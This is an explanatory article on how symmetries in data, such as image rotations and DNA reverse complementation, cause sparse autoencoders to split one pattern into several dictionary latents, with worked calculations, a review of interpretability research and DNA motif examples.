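# How Data Symmetries Affect the Features Found by Sparse Autoencoders

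## What are data symmetries and sparse feature dictionaries?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to rewrite the internal activity of a larger network as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list, called its dictionary. Researchers hope that each entry will stand for something a person can name, such as a topic in a text, a curve in an image or a site on DNA where a protein binds. A data symmetry is a reversible change to the input that preserves what matters about it, such as rotating a photograph of a galaxy by ninety degrees or reading a stretch of DNA from its opposite strand. The standard training procedure for SAEs doesn't account for these symmetries, which can affect the dictionary in ways that a reader may mistake for facts about the data.

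### Activations, features and superposition

When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activations. A layer with 512 neurons produces 512 numbers, which form a vector in a 512-dimensional space. Some individual neurons in image models are easy to interpret, such as those that respond to curves and little else, but most neurons in language models are not. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

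The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. It holds that a network represents each feature, meaning a property of the input, as a direction in activation space. The activation vector is then roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant offset, dᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features on any one input. Some of the best-known evidence for this linear form comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" lies near the vector for "queen". Whether a photograph contains a dog is a very complicated function of its pixels, but once the network has computed the answer, it only needs to add the "dog" direction,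 and only this last step is linear.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, stated the hypothesis in this form but conceded that they had no fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Their working definition was a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition leaves unclear whether a curve and the same curve upside down are one feature or two. Some properties may also not fit a single direction. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review work in which language models represent the days of the week around a circle in a plane. They also report a rival account in which ordinary one-dimensional features produce a similar circle.

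A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model can plausibly use many more features. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by using directions that overlap. It works because features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest example, which stores two features in a single number. The first feature adds 1 when present, and the second subtracts 1. A positive total then indicates the first feature, a negative total the second, and zero neither. This readout fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each feature independently occurs on one input in a hundred, that happens on one input in ten thousand, whereas a network that stored only one feature would miss the other on one input in a hundred. The readout has to be non-linear,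 because the best linear readout captures only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

Small networks learn such arrangements without being explicitly trained to. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and discarded the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

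### The sparse autoencoder

If a network stores its features in superposition, an interpreter has to recover the directions from the activations alone, without knowing the features in advance. An SAE does this in two steps. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, and its decoder turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the original vector:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

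E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each entry of z is a latent. A latent's value on a given input is its activation, and its column in D is its fixed direction. Together, these directions form the dictionary. A feature is a property that the model represents, and a latent may or may not capture one.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which in the original recipe has two terms:

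loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the sum of the latent activations and so pushes most latents to zero; the constant λ sets its weight. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) instead used TopK, which keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the others to zero. The loss is then the reconstruction error alone. TopK fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids the L1 penalty's side effect of shrinking the activations of latents that should be active. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4, an OpenAI large language model. Bricken and colleagues had trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a 512-neuron layer.

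Neither version of the loss measures whether the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent, by covering the whole space densely with latents, but nobody would learn anything from it. Dictionaries of ordinary size can also fit the data without finding the directions that generated it. In a synthetic test that Shi and colleagues review, two SAE variants explained about two thirds of the variance in the data while matching only 3 of the 3,200 generating directions. A TopK SAE matched nearly all of them on the same kind of data. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the right directions.

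The loss has no term for symmetry either. An SAE receives activation vectors one at a time, without any information about which ones came from the same image in different orientations.

### Groups, orbits and stabilisers

A square image still fits its original outline when rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. These four rotations form a group, which is a set of reversible transformations where performing any two in sequence is equivalent to performing a single member of the set. For example, two quarter turns make a half turn, and a quarter turn followed by a 270-degree turn restores the original image. Every group includes the transformation that does nothing, which here is the 0-degree rotation.

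The orbit of a pattern is the set of all versions of it that the group produces. Its stabiliser is the set of transformations in the group that leave it unchanged.

| Pattern in the image | Versions in its orbit | Rotations in its stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| The letter F | 4 | 0° |
| The letter Z | 2 | 0°, 180° |
| A plus sign | 1 | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° |

The size of the orbit times the size of the stabiliser always equals the size of the group, which is four here, so the more symmetrical a pattern is, the fewer distinct versions it has.

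A function f of the image is invariant if f(gx) = f(x) for every image x and every transformation g in the group. The number of dark pixels, for example, is invariant under these rotations. A function is equivariant if its output changes in a fixed, predictable way when the input is transformed. Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right acts on the output. For example, a detector might return four numbers, one for how well the image matches an F in each of its four orientations. A quarter turn of the image moves every number one place along the list, so the new output can be worked out from the old one and the rotation. The brightness of the top left pixel is neither invariant nor equivariant, because after a quarter turn it depends on what was in a different corner.

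A network trained on symmetric data is not necessarily symmetric itself. Its activations for a rotated image may have no simple relation to its activations for the upright one, and even if the relation is simple, the two activation vectors usually differ. Erdogan and Lucic argue that an ordinary SAE may then need different directions for the same object. The SAE may therefore learn symmetry copies, which are latents that represent the same pattern and differ only by a transformation in the group.

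Most of the evidence on SAEs concerns three symmetries. The simplest is reverse complementation in DNA. DNA's two strands run in opposite directions, and A always pairs with T and C with G, so reversing one strand's sequence and swapping each letter for its partner gives the sequence of the other strand. For example, AGATAA reversed is AATAGA, and swapping the letters gives TTATCT. Performing the operation twice restores the original, so the group has two elements and most sequences have an orbit of size two. A few, such as GAATTC, are their own reverse complement and have an orbit of size one. AGATAA and TTATCT describe the same piece of a molecule, but a model that takes in DNA as text receives them as two different strings.

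For images, the usual group has eight transformations: the four rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, each with or without a mirror reflection. The letter F has eight versions under this group, four of them mirrored. Whether these transformations are symmetries depends on the data. Galaxies and cells under a microscope have no correct orientation, but rotating a handwritten 6 by 180 degrees turns it into a 9.

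Translation moves a pattern to another position in an image or sequence. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position, are equivariant to translation by construction, as *Symmetry-driven graph neural networks* (2021) notes in its background section. In practice the symmetry is only approximate, because a large enough shift pushes part of the pattern off the edge of the image.

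### Splitting and absorption by meaning

Dictionaries divide features in ways unrelated to symmetry. In feature splitting, several narrower latents replace one broad latent, usually as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits, in a dictionary of 512 latents. In a dictionary of 4,096, they found three: one mainly for the letters, one mainly for the digits, and one for strings that encode readable text.

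Feature absorption occurs when a general latent fails to fire on some inputs it should cover because a more specific latent represents the general feature there. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) named the effect and gives an example from SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. A latent for words beginning with S did not fire on the word "short". Instead, a latent for "short" fired and also supplied the "begins with S" direction. This lowers the sparsity penalty because one latent is active instead of two, and the reconstruction is just as good.

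In both cases the latents differ in meaning, whereas symmetry copies do not. This suggests that symmetry copies can be distinguished by transforming the input and checking whether the activation moves from one latent to the other. For example, a quarter turn can turn an upright F into a sideways one, but no rotation turns letters into digits.

Even a split by meaning may not reflect the model, because the training objective can favour many latents where there are few features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two.

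### Why the dictionary's contents matter

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) shows that smaller dictionaries omit features that larger ones contain, and that the latents of larger dictionaries often break down into combinations of latents from smaller ones. These findings are a reason for caution about the common practice of treating a dictionary as an inventory of what a network represents and counting its entries on that basis. Symmetry copies would distort the count further, and by different amounts for different patterns.

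People also label latents one at a time. Usually, a language model receives texts on which a latent is strongly active, writes a description, and uses it to predict the latent's activation on other texts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) lists the first five latents of one dictionary with their labels and scores. The label "legal terms and court case references" scores 0.19 and a label about the letter W scores 0.55, where 1 would be a perfect correlation between predicted and actual activations. This procedure doesn't compare latents with each other, so two symmetry copies can easily receive unrelated names.

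The consequences are most serious in science, where researchers use SAEs to look for things they do not already know. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that SAEs are best at this, since simpler methods often beat them at detecting concepts chosen in advance. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, fits statistical models that link latents to biological measurements, though its documentation presents this as an initial step, not a validated tool for discovery. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Structure in Small Gene Language Models* (2025) reports latents in HyenaDNA, a DNA language model, that match known binding sites for transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. Those latents were usually right when they fired but missed a varying share of the sites, which the paper attributes to the complexity and redundancy of regulatory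 DNA. A latent that recognised only one of a site's two spellings would produce the same pattern.

Designers of neural networks have long been able to build known symmetries into them. In *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning*, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein (2025) introduce the mathematics behind a field that does this. They note that built-in assumptions are particularly important when data are scarce, and that in the early 2020s designers converged on the transformer, a general-purpose architecture, for almost every kind of data. Interpretability researchers still need to settle how a symmetry in the data affects the dictionary that an SAE learns. They also need to settle whether, when they know the symmetry in advance, they should build it into the SAE or train an ordinary one and look for the symmetry afterwards.

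## Why does one pattern become several features?

An SAE can need several latents for one pattern because each latent has a single fixed direction. The number of copies depends on the pattern's symmetry, how far its direction moves, and how many latents the dictionary has available. When few are available, one latent can cover two nearby directions with a small loss of accuracy.

### How a transformation moves a direction

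Let x be an input, such as an image, and let a(x) be the activation vector that one layer produces for it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a(x) is roughly a sum of feature directions dᵢ scaled by strengths zᵢ. Erdogan and Lucic extend the hypothesis to symmetric data with one more assumption: transforming the input by a group element g multiplies the activations by a matrix ρ(g), which is the same for every input. Then

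a(gx) = ρ(g)a(x) = z₁ρ(g)d₁ + z₂ρ(g)d₂ + …

The strengths stay the same, but each direction dᵢ becomes ρ(g)dᵢ. An image with a strong curve still has a strong curve after a quarter turn, but the model represents the curve along a different direction. If the model's activations don't change, ρ(g) is the identity matrix and the SAE needs no copies.

The second equality is only algebra, but whether ρ(g) exists is an empirical question. Erdogan and Lucic tested it by fitting activation transformation matrices to several image models. In a small convolutional network trained on pictures of simple shapes, the fitted matrix for rotations explained 99 per cent of the variance in the transformed activations, while assuming that the activations stay the same explained 18 per cent. In a model of blood-cell images the figures were 88 and 78 per cent, so a linear map is a good approximation there but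 leaves 12 per cent of the variance unexplained. In a vision transformer trained on ordinary photographs, assuming no change explained 95 per cent. Most directions in that model probably move very little, though the average could be this high even if a few features move a lot.

### Counting the copies

The rule that links orbits and stabilisers holds for a feature's direction d as well as for patterns. If g moves d to a new direction, then so does any stabiliser element followed by g, so each new direction comes from equally many group elements. It follows that

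number of distinct directions = size of the group ÷ size of the stabiliser of d

The pattern's shape sets an upper limit on how many features it can become. If a half turn leaves the pattern unchanged, the model receives the same input before and after the turn and produces the same activations, so the half turn must be in the direction's stabiliser too. The direction's stabiliser can be larger than the pattern's, because a model may respond identically to different versions of the pattern.

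Suppose that a DNA model represents 1,000 motifs, which are short recurring sequences, and that 200 of them are palindromic, meaning that they are their own reverse complement. Each palindromic motif has one direction and each of the other 800 has two, so a dictionary that distinguishes the strands needs 1,800 latents. If the model's activations were the same for both strands, 1,000 would be enough. The number of latents alone doesn't determine the number of motifs, because a dictionary of 1,800 latents could also come from 900 non-palindromic motifs with two directions each, or from 1,800 motifs in a model that doesn't distinguish the strands.

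The numbers are larger for images. The 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with or without a mirror reflection, form a group of 32 transformations.

| Pattern | Transformations that leave it unchanged | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | All 32 | 1 |
| Straight line | 4: no turn, a half turn, and the reflections along and across the line | 8 |
| Arc | 2: no turn, and the reflection that swaps its ends | 16 |
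| Handed shape, such as the letter F | 1: no turn | 32 |

A model that distinguishes every version needs 57 latents for these four patterns, and a model that distinguishes none needs four.

The same count works when the group acts on concepts instead of images. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, apply it to the 24 major and minor triads of Western music. Transposition and inversion can turn any triad into any other, and only the identity leaves a triad unchanged, so the group has 24 elements. The paper also covers stars on the celestial sphere. A star's stabiliser is the set of all rotations about the axis through it, and its orbit is the whole sphere, which has infinitely many points.

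### When two copies share a latent

So far each direction has had its own latent. Now suppose a pattern has two copies, whose directions d₁ and d₂ are unit vectors with cosine similarity c. The copies occur equally often, always at the same strength and never together. If the SAE has only one latent for both, the best direction for that latent is halfway between d₁ and d₂, which leaves (1 − c)/2 of the variance unexplained. That is 50 per cent when the copies are at right angles (c = 0), 5 per cent when c = 0.9 and 0.5 per cent when c = 0.99.

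Whether the second latent is worth having depends on how else the SAE could use it. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAE training as a problem of allocating latents to features. The total loss is the sum, over all features, of each feature's frequency times the error that remains given the number of latents allocated to it. If every feature is a single direction, the best allocation gives one latent to each feature, from most to least frequent, until the latents run out.

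This model also applies to symmetry copies. If a pattern occurs on 1 per cent of inputs and its copies are at right angles, a second latent reduces the error as much as a latent for a new feature that occurs on one input in 200. At c = 0.9, the second latent reduces the error only as much as one for a new feature that occurs on one input in 2,000. So a dictionary of limited size should merge the copies of patterns that are rare or that the model represents almost invariantly, and keep separate copies of common patterns whose directions change a lot under the symmetry. This prediction is derived from the loss. In a toy experiment with known features, Erdogan and Lucic found that SAEs with too few latents learned directions that matched none of the true ones.

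The encoder must also distinguish the copies. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that each type of SAE can only pick out regions of a certain shape. A ReLU latent fires on everything beyond a flat boundary, whereas a TopK latent fires only when its signal is among the k largest, so its region tends to be a wedge of directions. At c = 0.9, a ReLU latent whose encoder points along d₁ receives a signal of 1 from its own copy and 0.9 from the other. A threshold between those values separates them only if the pattern's strength varies by less than about 10 per cent. The encoder can instead subtract the part that the copies share, but the remainder is small, so the encoder has to amplify it along with any noise. Both problems make the SAE more likely to merge nearly parallel copies.

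In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) studies which sets of latents could be optimal for an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and no restrictions on the encoder. His main condition relates the angles between latents to the way they fire. He first centres the activations on their means and scales them so that "off" becomes −1. In an optimal set, the list of a latent's cosines with all the others, with signs reversed, must lie in the convex hull of the activations that the other latents show while this one is off. The convex hull is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains those activations. If the list lies outside the hull, some small change to the activations lowers the loss.

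In a pair of symmetry copies, the second latent is sometimes off and sometimes on while the first is off. Its "off" value is −1 on this scale, and its "on" value is 199 if the two copies together occur on 1 per cent of inputs. The range from −1 to 199 contains every possible cosine, so the pair meets the condition at any angle. Dorrell states more generally that mutually exclusive categories are stable whatever their directions, provided that at least half the inputs contain none of them. If the copies always fire together, the second is always off while the first is off. The range then shrinks to the single value −1, and only two identical directions meet the condition. The SAE then does better with one latent along d₁ + d₂.

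Dorrell's condition also implies that an optimal latent never fires only while another latent is active, unless the two share a direction. In Dorrell's example, "labrador" and "dog" latents cannot coexist, and the same argument applies to "curve at 90 degrees" and "curve at any angle". So under an L1 penalty, an ideal dictionary contains either separate latents for the versions of a curve or a merged latent, but not the separate latents plus a general one that fires on all versions. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Dorrell checked 14 million pairs of latents on the type of text that the SAE was trained on and found no violations. The condition is necessary but not sufficient for optimality, and it doesn't predict which of the permitted dictionaries a real encoder will learn.

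### Copies, sums and differences

Two copies d₁ and d₂ at right angles span a plane, which a dictionary could also describe using the unit vectors s, along d₁ + d₂, and t, along d₁ − d₂. Swapping the copies leaves s unchanged and reverses t, so a latent for s would mean "this pattern, in either version", and a signed latent for t would indicate which version it was. Many people would find this pair more informative than the two copies.

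The sparsity penalty favors one latent per copy over the sum and difference. Both reconstruct d₁ perfectly, but with one latent per copy the SAE needs a single activation of 1, for an L1 penalty of 1. With the sum and difference it needs 0.71 of s and 0.71 of t, for a penalty of 1.41. The gap is smaller when the copies are closer together, but at c = 0.9 the penalty for the sum and difference is still 1.20. A TopK SAE has the same bias, because the sum and difference use two of its k active latents instead of one. Ordinary latents also can't be negative, so the SAE would need three latents, for s, t and −t.

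These figures are a special case of a published theorem. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) consider inputs that contain a shared component of size a and a separate component of size b at right angles to it. If each component has its own latent, the activations sum to a + b. A single latent that points along their combination has an activation of √(a² + b²), which is always less. They conclude that both L1 and TopK strictly favour the mixed latent when reconstruction is equally good. They study splitting by meaning, but a symmetry copy has the same structure, with s as the shared component and t or −t as the separate one. To discourage splitting, they add a penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions. The penalty grows with the square of the cosine between the two directions, so it would penalise nearly parallel copies but not copies at right angles.

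The pair's advantage depends on the copies appearing separately. When both are present at equal strength, the sparsity penalty is 2 for the pair and 1.41 for the sum. The sum and difference have a lower average penalty than the pair once more than about 41 per cent of the pattern's occurrences involve both copies. But an SAE with room for three latents can do better than s, t and −t by keeping one latent for each copy and adding a third for the two together. The penalty is then 1 when one copy is present and 1.41 when both are. A wide dictionary therefore tends to gain latents for combinations of copies, and these latents are easy to mistake for new patterns.

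In the extreme case, the copies point in exactly opposite directions (c = −1), and a single non-negative latent can't represent both. This could happen if a DNA model marked the strand it was reading by moving its activations one way or the other along t. Dorrell discusses a finding by Sun and colleagues that SAEs for Gemma 2, a Google language model, contain pairs of opposite latents, each active on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs. The pairs disappeared when the SAE could use negative activations. Dorrell solved the one-dimensional case exactly and showed that, when the penalty is small, a quantity gets one latent if it is above its minimum on less than half of the inputs, and two opposite latents if it is above it more often. The pairs in Gemma 2 can therefore be explained without any symmetry in the data, and an opposite pair in a DNA model would not on its own show that the model distinguishes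 strands.

### Rotation by any angle

Ghosh, Low and colleagues (2023) note in *Dictionary Learning under Symmetries via Group Representations* that you can make a dictionary symmetric under a finite group by adding every transformed copy of its elements, but that this fails even in principle when the symmetry is continuous. Galaxies, for example, appear at every angle, so no finite set of rotated copies would include them all.

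In the simplest continuous case, rotating the input moves a feature's direction around a circle in a plane. Suppose an SAE covers this circle with K evenly spaced latents. If only the nearest latent fires, the mean share of variance that it misses is

½ × (1 − sin(2π/K) ÷ (2π/K))

Alternatively, the SAE can reconstruct each direction exactly by combining the two nearest latents. The total activation is then more than 1, which raises the L1 penalty.

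| Latents on the circle | Mean error with one latent active | Extra L1 cost of exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 27% |
| 8 | 5% | 5.5% |
| 16 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 32 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Each doubling of K divides both figures by about four, but neither reaches zero, so splitting has no natural stopping point. The number of latents on a circle therefore depends more on the size of the dictionary than on the model. Directions can also follow more complicated closed curves that wind through several planes at once. Nearby angles then have less similar directions, so the same accuracy requires more latents.

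Michaud and colleagues saw this tiling when they trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into arcs, with one latent firing on each arc. Adding latents kept lowering the loss slightly until there were dozens. They worried that common features of this kind could use up latents that would otherwise go to rarer features. In one simulation with a single such feature, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

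A circle is unlikely to cause that much damage, because its error with K latents falls as 1/K², so each extra latent soon adds little. If a circular feature occurs on 1 per cent of inputs, the best allocation gives it about 19 latents when the rarest feature in the dictionary occurs on one input in 100,000, and about 40 when the rarest occurs on one in a million. Larger symmetry groups need more latents. The error for an orbit with D dimensions falls roughly as K^(−2/D), and in the model of Michaud and colleagues the problem starts when 2/D is smaller than a number describing how quickly feature frequencies fall off. They used 0.5 for this number in their simulation, which puts the limit at D = 4. A pattern that can rotate, change size and move in two directions has four dimensions, so it reaches this limit. These estimates are derived from an idealised model, and Michaud and colleagues say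 that they don't know the relevant exponents for real networks.

However, they also report that the SAEs stopped tiling early when the strength of the circular feature varied, so that the points filled a ring instead of lying on a circle. The likely reason is that no single threshold makes a ReLU latent fire over a narrow range of angles at every strength. A threshold that makes a latent fire within 22.5 degrees of its direction on a circle of radius 1 makes it fire within about 62 degrees at radius 2, and not at all at radius 0.5. TopK latents compete by direction and should have less difficulty with this, so the two types of SAE may split a rotating feature to different depths.

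Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries explains why features keep splitting when the number of latents is unlimited. If an input activates two latents with different directions, a new latent that points at the input can reconstruct it equally well with less total activation. One optimal dictionary therefore has a latent for every ray of data, meaning every distinct direction from the SAE's offset in which inputs lie. A pattern that appears alone in four orientations produces four rays, so splitting stops at four latents. A circle produces infinitely many rays, and on a real dataset splitting would end only when each distinct example had its own latent.

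### Feature manifolds

Researchers call a curved set of activations like this circle a feature manifold, and language models contain many of them. Some come from a different kind of symmetry. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) show in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* that how often two months appear near each other in text depends almost entirely on the number of months between them, so January and February appear together about as often as June and July. They prove that word embeddings trained on such statistics place the months on a circle, with coordinates that vary as sines and cosines of the time of year. Sine and cosine come in pairs of equal strength because moving every month forward by the same amount mixes the two. The circle persisted in embeddings of moderate size even after they removed every sentence containing two months,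 because many other words also carry seasonal information.

Storan and colleagues extended the theory to other groups. In Bach's chorales, the symmetry of transposition and inversion accounts for 82 per cent of the structure in how chords co-occur, and the theory predicted the learned chord embeddings with an average cosine of 0.98. For a group of two elements, the theory's building blocks are the sum and the difference. A word-embedding model has no sparsity penalty and keeps the strongest patterns of variation, so it learns the kind of code that an SAE's sparsity penalty discourages. The same symmetric data can thus produce sines and cosines in the model and a ring of separate latents in an SAE trained to interpret it.

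The calendar's symmetry maps one concept to another, such as "March" to "April", so having a separate latent for each month loses nothing. A curve at 30 degrees and the same curve at 60 degrees, however, are one pattern in two orientations. One cannot distinguish these two cases from the geometry alone, so one still has to transform the input.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) describe how an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that contains the manifold, and together they represent every point on it. For a circle, these could be four latents along the two axes of the plane. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and the latents rarely fire together. In dilution, many latents with overlapping regions fire at once, and no small group is enough to represent the manifold. Capture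 is hard to achieve with an L1 penalty partly because the penalty is 27 per cent higher for the four-latent version than for a very fine tiling, as the table above shows.

To see which of these happens in practice, Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. They measured how many latents it took to rebuild each of the manifolds for concepts such as colours, temperatures, days of the week and years. Each manifold consistently took far more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime. On the manifold for years, most SAEs had some latents that fired on every tenth year, following the last digit, and others that followed the decade. In a synthetic test with known manifolds, capture was best with an intermediate number of active latents. Real dictionaries are therefore messier than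 the even tiling in the calculation above, and a single rotating pattern could produce a mix of latents for narrow and broad ranges of angles.

They also found that the angle between two latents poorly predicted whether both belonged to the same manifold, while patterns of joint firing predicted this much better. The copy calculation suggests the same for symmetry. Two copies can be at right angles, like two unrelated features, but we may be able to tell that they belong together because they almost never fire on the same input.

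### Many equally good dictionaries

Symmetry also has a consequence for the dictionary as a whole. Suppose the map R = ρ(g) is orthogonal, meaning it preserves lengths and angles. Suppose also that the activations are symmetric under R, so each activation vector a is as common as its transformed version Ra. We can build a second SAE from the best possible SAE for these activations by replacing every direction d with Rd and the offset b with Rb, and having the encoder undo R before it does anything else.

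The new SAE produces the same latent activations for Ra as the old one does for a, so the sparsity penalty is the same. Its reconstruction is R times the old reconstruction, and since R preserves lengths, the error is the same too. Because a and Ra are equally common, the two SAEs have the same average loss. Transforming a best dictionary therefore gives another best dictionary. If R stretched some directions, the errors would change and the result would hold only approximately. Erdogan and Lucic do not constrain the matrices they fit to be orthogonal.

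Similar derivations have been published for other models. *Noether* (2021) shows that when a dataset is symmetric under rotation, rotating a network's first-layer weights leaves the loss unchanged. *Symmetry Breaking Is the Price of Finite Capacity* (Chlon and Chlon, 2026) proves that the set of best models is symmetric whenever the task is symmetric and the class of models contains the transformed copies of its members. A single best model must therefore be symmetric, but when there are several, each can break the symmetry while the set as a whole preserves it.

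If an SAE had a unique best dictionary, it would have to contain whole orbits. Transforming the dictionary would only reorder its latents, so a latent for a curve in one orientation would imply a latent for each of the others. With limited capacity, however, there may be no unique best dictionary. Suppose a pattern has four equally common orientations, with directions at right angles, and the SAE has only three latents for them. The best it can do is represent three orientations perfectly and miss the fourth, which leaves 25 per cent of the variance unexplained. A set of three latents that stays the same under a quarter turn leaves at least 50 per cent unexplained. The best dictionary is therefore asymmetric, and it has four equally good versions that differ only in which orientation they omit. A missing orientation in a trained dictionary is thus weak evidence that the model treats that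 orientation differently.

Chlon and Chlon derive the same effect for attention heads, the parts of a transformer that compare tokens. To compute the cosine between two directions in three-dimensional space, a head has to multiply three pairs of coordinates and add the results. If it can compute only two products, it has to ignore one axis, and it does equally well whichever axis it ignores. For a family of rotation-symmetric comparisons, they predicted that the best head would be symmetric only when its size was 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Heads they trained with a squared-error loss broke the symmetry at the predicted sizes in between. More data or longer training would not have restored it. Their experiments didn't involve SAEs, but an SAE's limited capacity creates the same kind of problem.

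Dictionaries may be more stable than the discussion above suggests. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove that if activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and those directions occur in sufficiently varied combinations, then only one efficient dictionary describes the activations exactly, apart from the order of its entries. Larger SAEs should then keep the features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. In tests on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 latents. General features that had disappeared through splitting sometimes returned at the largest sizes. This seems to conflict with Dorrell's result on "dog" and "labrador", but the two theories assume different sparsity rules. An L1 penalty applies to every activation, whereas the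 theory of Peng and colleagues limits only how many latents may be active, so a general latent adds no penalty if the total stays within that limit.

Symmetric data can violate this theorem's conditions. The theorem requires every combination of up to a certain number of directions to occur, including combinations of a pattern with its own copies, but a galaxy is never at two angles at once. A rotating feature also has no finite list of directions to recover. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for a sparse code to be unique, which is that the smallest set of linearly dependent directions in the dictionary must have more than twice as many members as there are active latents. Any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent, so the condition fails for a tiled circle as soon as two latents are active.

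The circle also has infinitely many best tilings. Rotating all the latents in an eight-latent tiling by ten degrees, for example, gives a different dictionary with exactly the same loss. Only the random starting weights and the order of the training data determine which tiling the SAE learns. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this is one reason two SAEs trained on the same activations learn different latents.

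## How do DNA models represent the two strands?

DNA is the simplest place to look for symmetry copies, because each pattern has at most two versions. A dictionary can contain a latent for each version, a single latent for both, or a latent for only one. Several research groups have trained SAEs on DNA models and found latents that match the binding sites of known proteins. None appears to have systematically counted how many of these latents come in strand pairs. This count needs care, because the two strands are interchangeable for some biological purposes but not others.

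### When the strands are equivalent

Taking the reverse complement amounts to turning the double helix end over end, and proteins that bind double-stranded DNA can do so in either orientation. The protein GATA1, which helps control red blood cell production, binds sites such as AGATAA. It binds equally well where the written sequence is TTATCT, but faces the other way.

CACGTG is different because it is its own reverse complement, so it reads the same on both strands and one latent is enough to represent it. The proteins that recognise it bind in pairs, one partner to each half of the site, so flipping the site doesn't affect binding.

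Exact palindromes are rare. A sequence with an odd number of letters can't be one, because its middle letter would have to be its own partner. In a six-letter palindrome, the first three letters determine the rest, so only 64 of the 4,096 possible sequences qualify. The other 4,032 form 2,016 pairs of reverse complements.

Real motifs vary somewhat in spelling, so a motif can be palindromic even when most of its spellings are not. The MEF2 proteins, which are active in muscle development, bind CTA, then four letters that are each A or T, then TAG. This pattern is its own reverse complement, but only 4 of its 16 spellings are. A latent for the whole motif would therefore need no partner, though a latent for a particular spelling often would.

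### When direction matters

Cells copy a gene into RNA from one strand and in one direction, and several later steps depend on that direction. Splicing removes stretches called introns from the RNA. Most introns start with GT and end with AG, in DNA letters. On the opposite strand, the same intron starts with CT and ends with AC, which the splicing machinery generally doesn't recognise. Codons, the three-letter sequences that specify a protein's amino acids, also change meaning on the opposite strand. ATG marks the start of a protein, but its reverse complement, CAT, codes for histidine. The stop signal TAA becomes TTA, which codes for leucine.

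The reverse complement of a gene therefore still describes a gene, but in the opposite direction, so whether a sequence contains a gene is an invariant property and the gene's direction is not. *Reverse–Complement Consistency for DNA Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction between prediction tasks. A single label for a whole sequence, such as whether it is a promoter (the region where transcription starts), should be invariant. A profile with a value at every position should be equivariant, so before comparing the outputs for a sequence and its reverse complement, one has to reverse the order of the positions in one of them and, if the model gives a separate profile for each strand, swap its profiles.

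If a dictionary has only one latent for coding sequence on either strand, it shows where the genes are but not which way they run. Merging the latents for the two strands can even lose information about a property that stays the same under reverse complementing. For example, the protein CTCF helps fold the genome into loops, usually between two binding sites that point towards each other (→ ←). Reverse complementing the whole sequence swaps the order of the sites and flips each arrow, which gives → ← again. Two sites that point away from each other (← →) also stay that way. But a merged latent for "CTCF site in either direction" fires twice for both arrangements, so it doesn't distinguish a likely loop from an unlikely one.

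### Why latents are hard to match across strands

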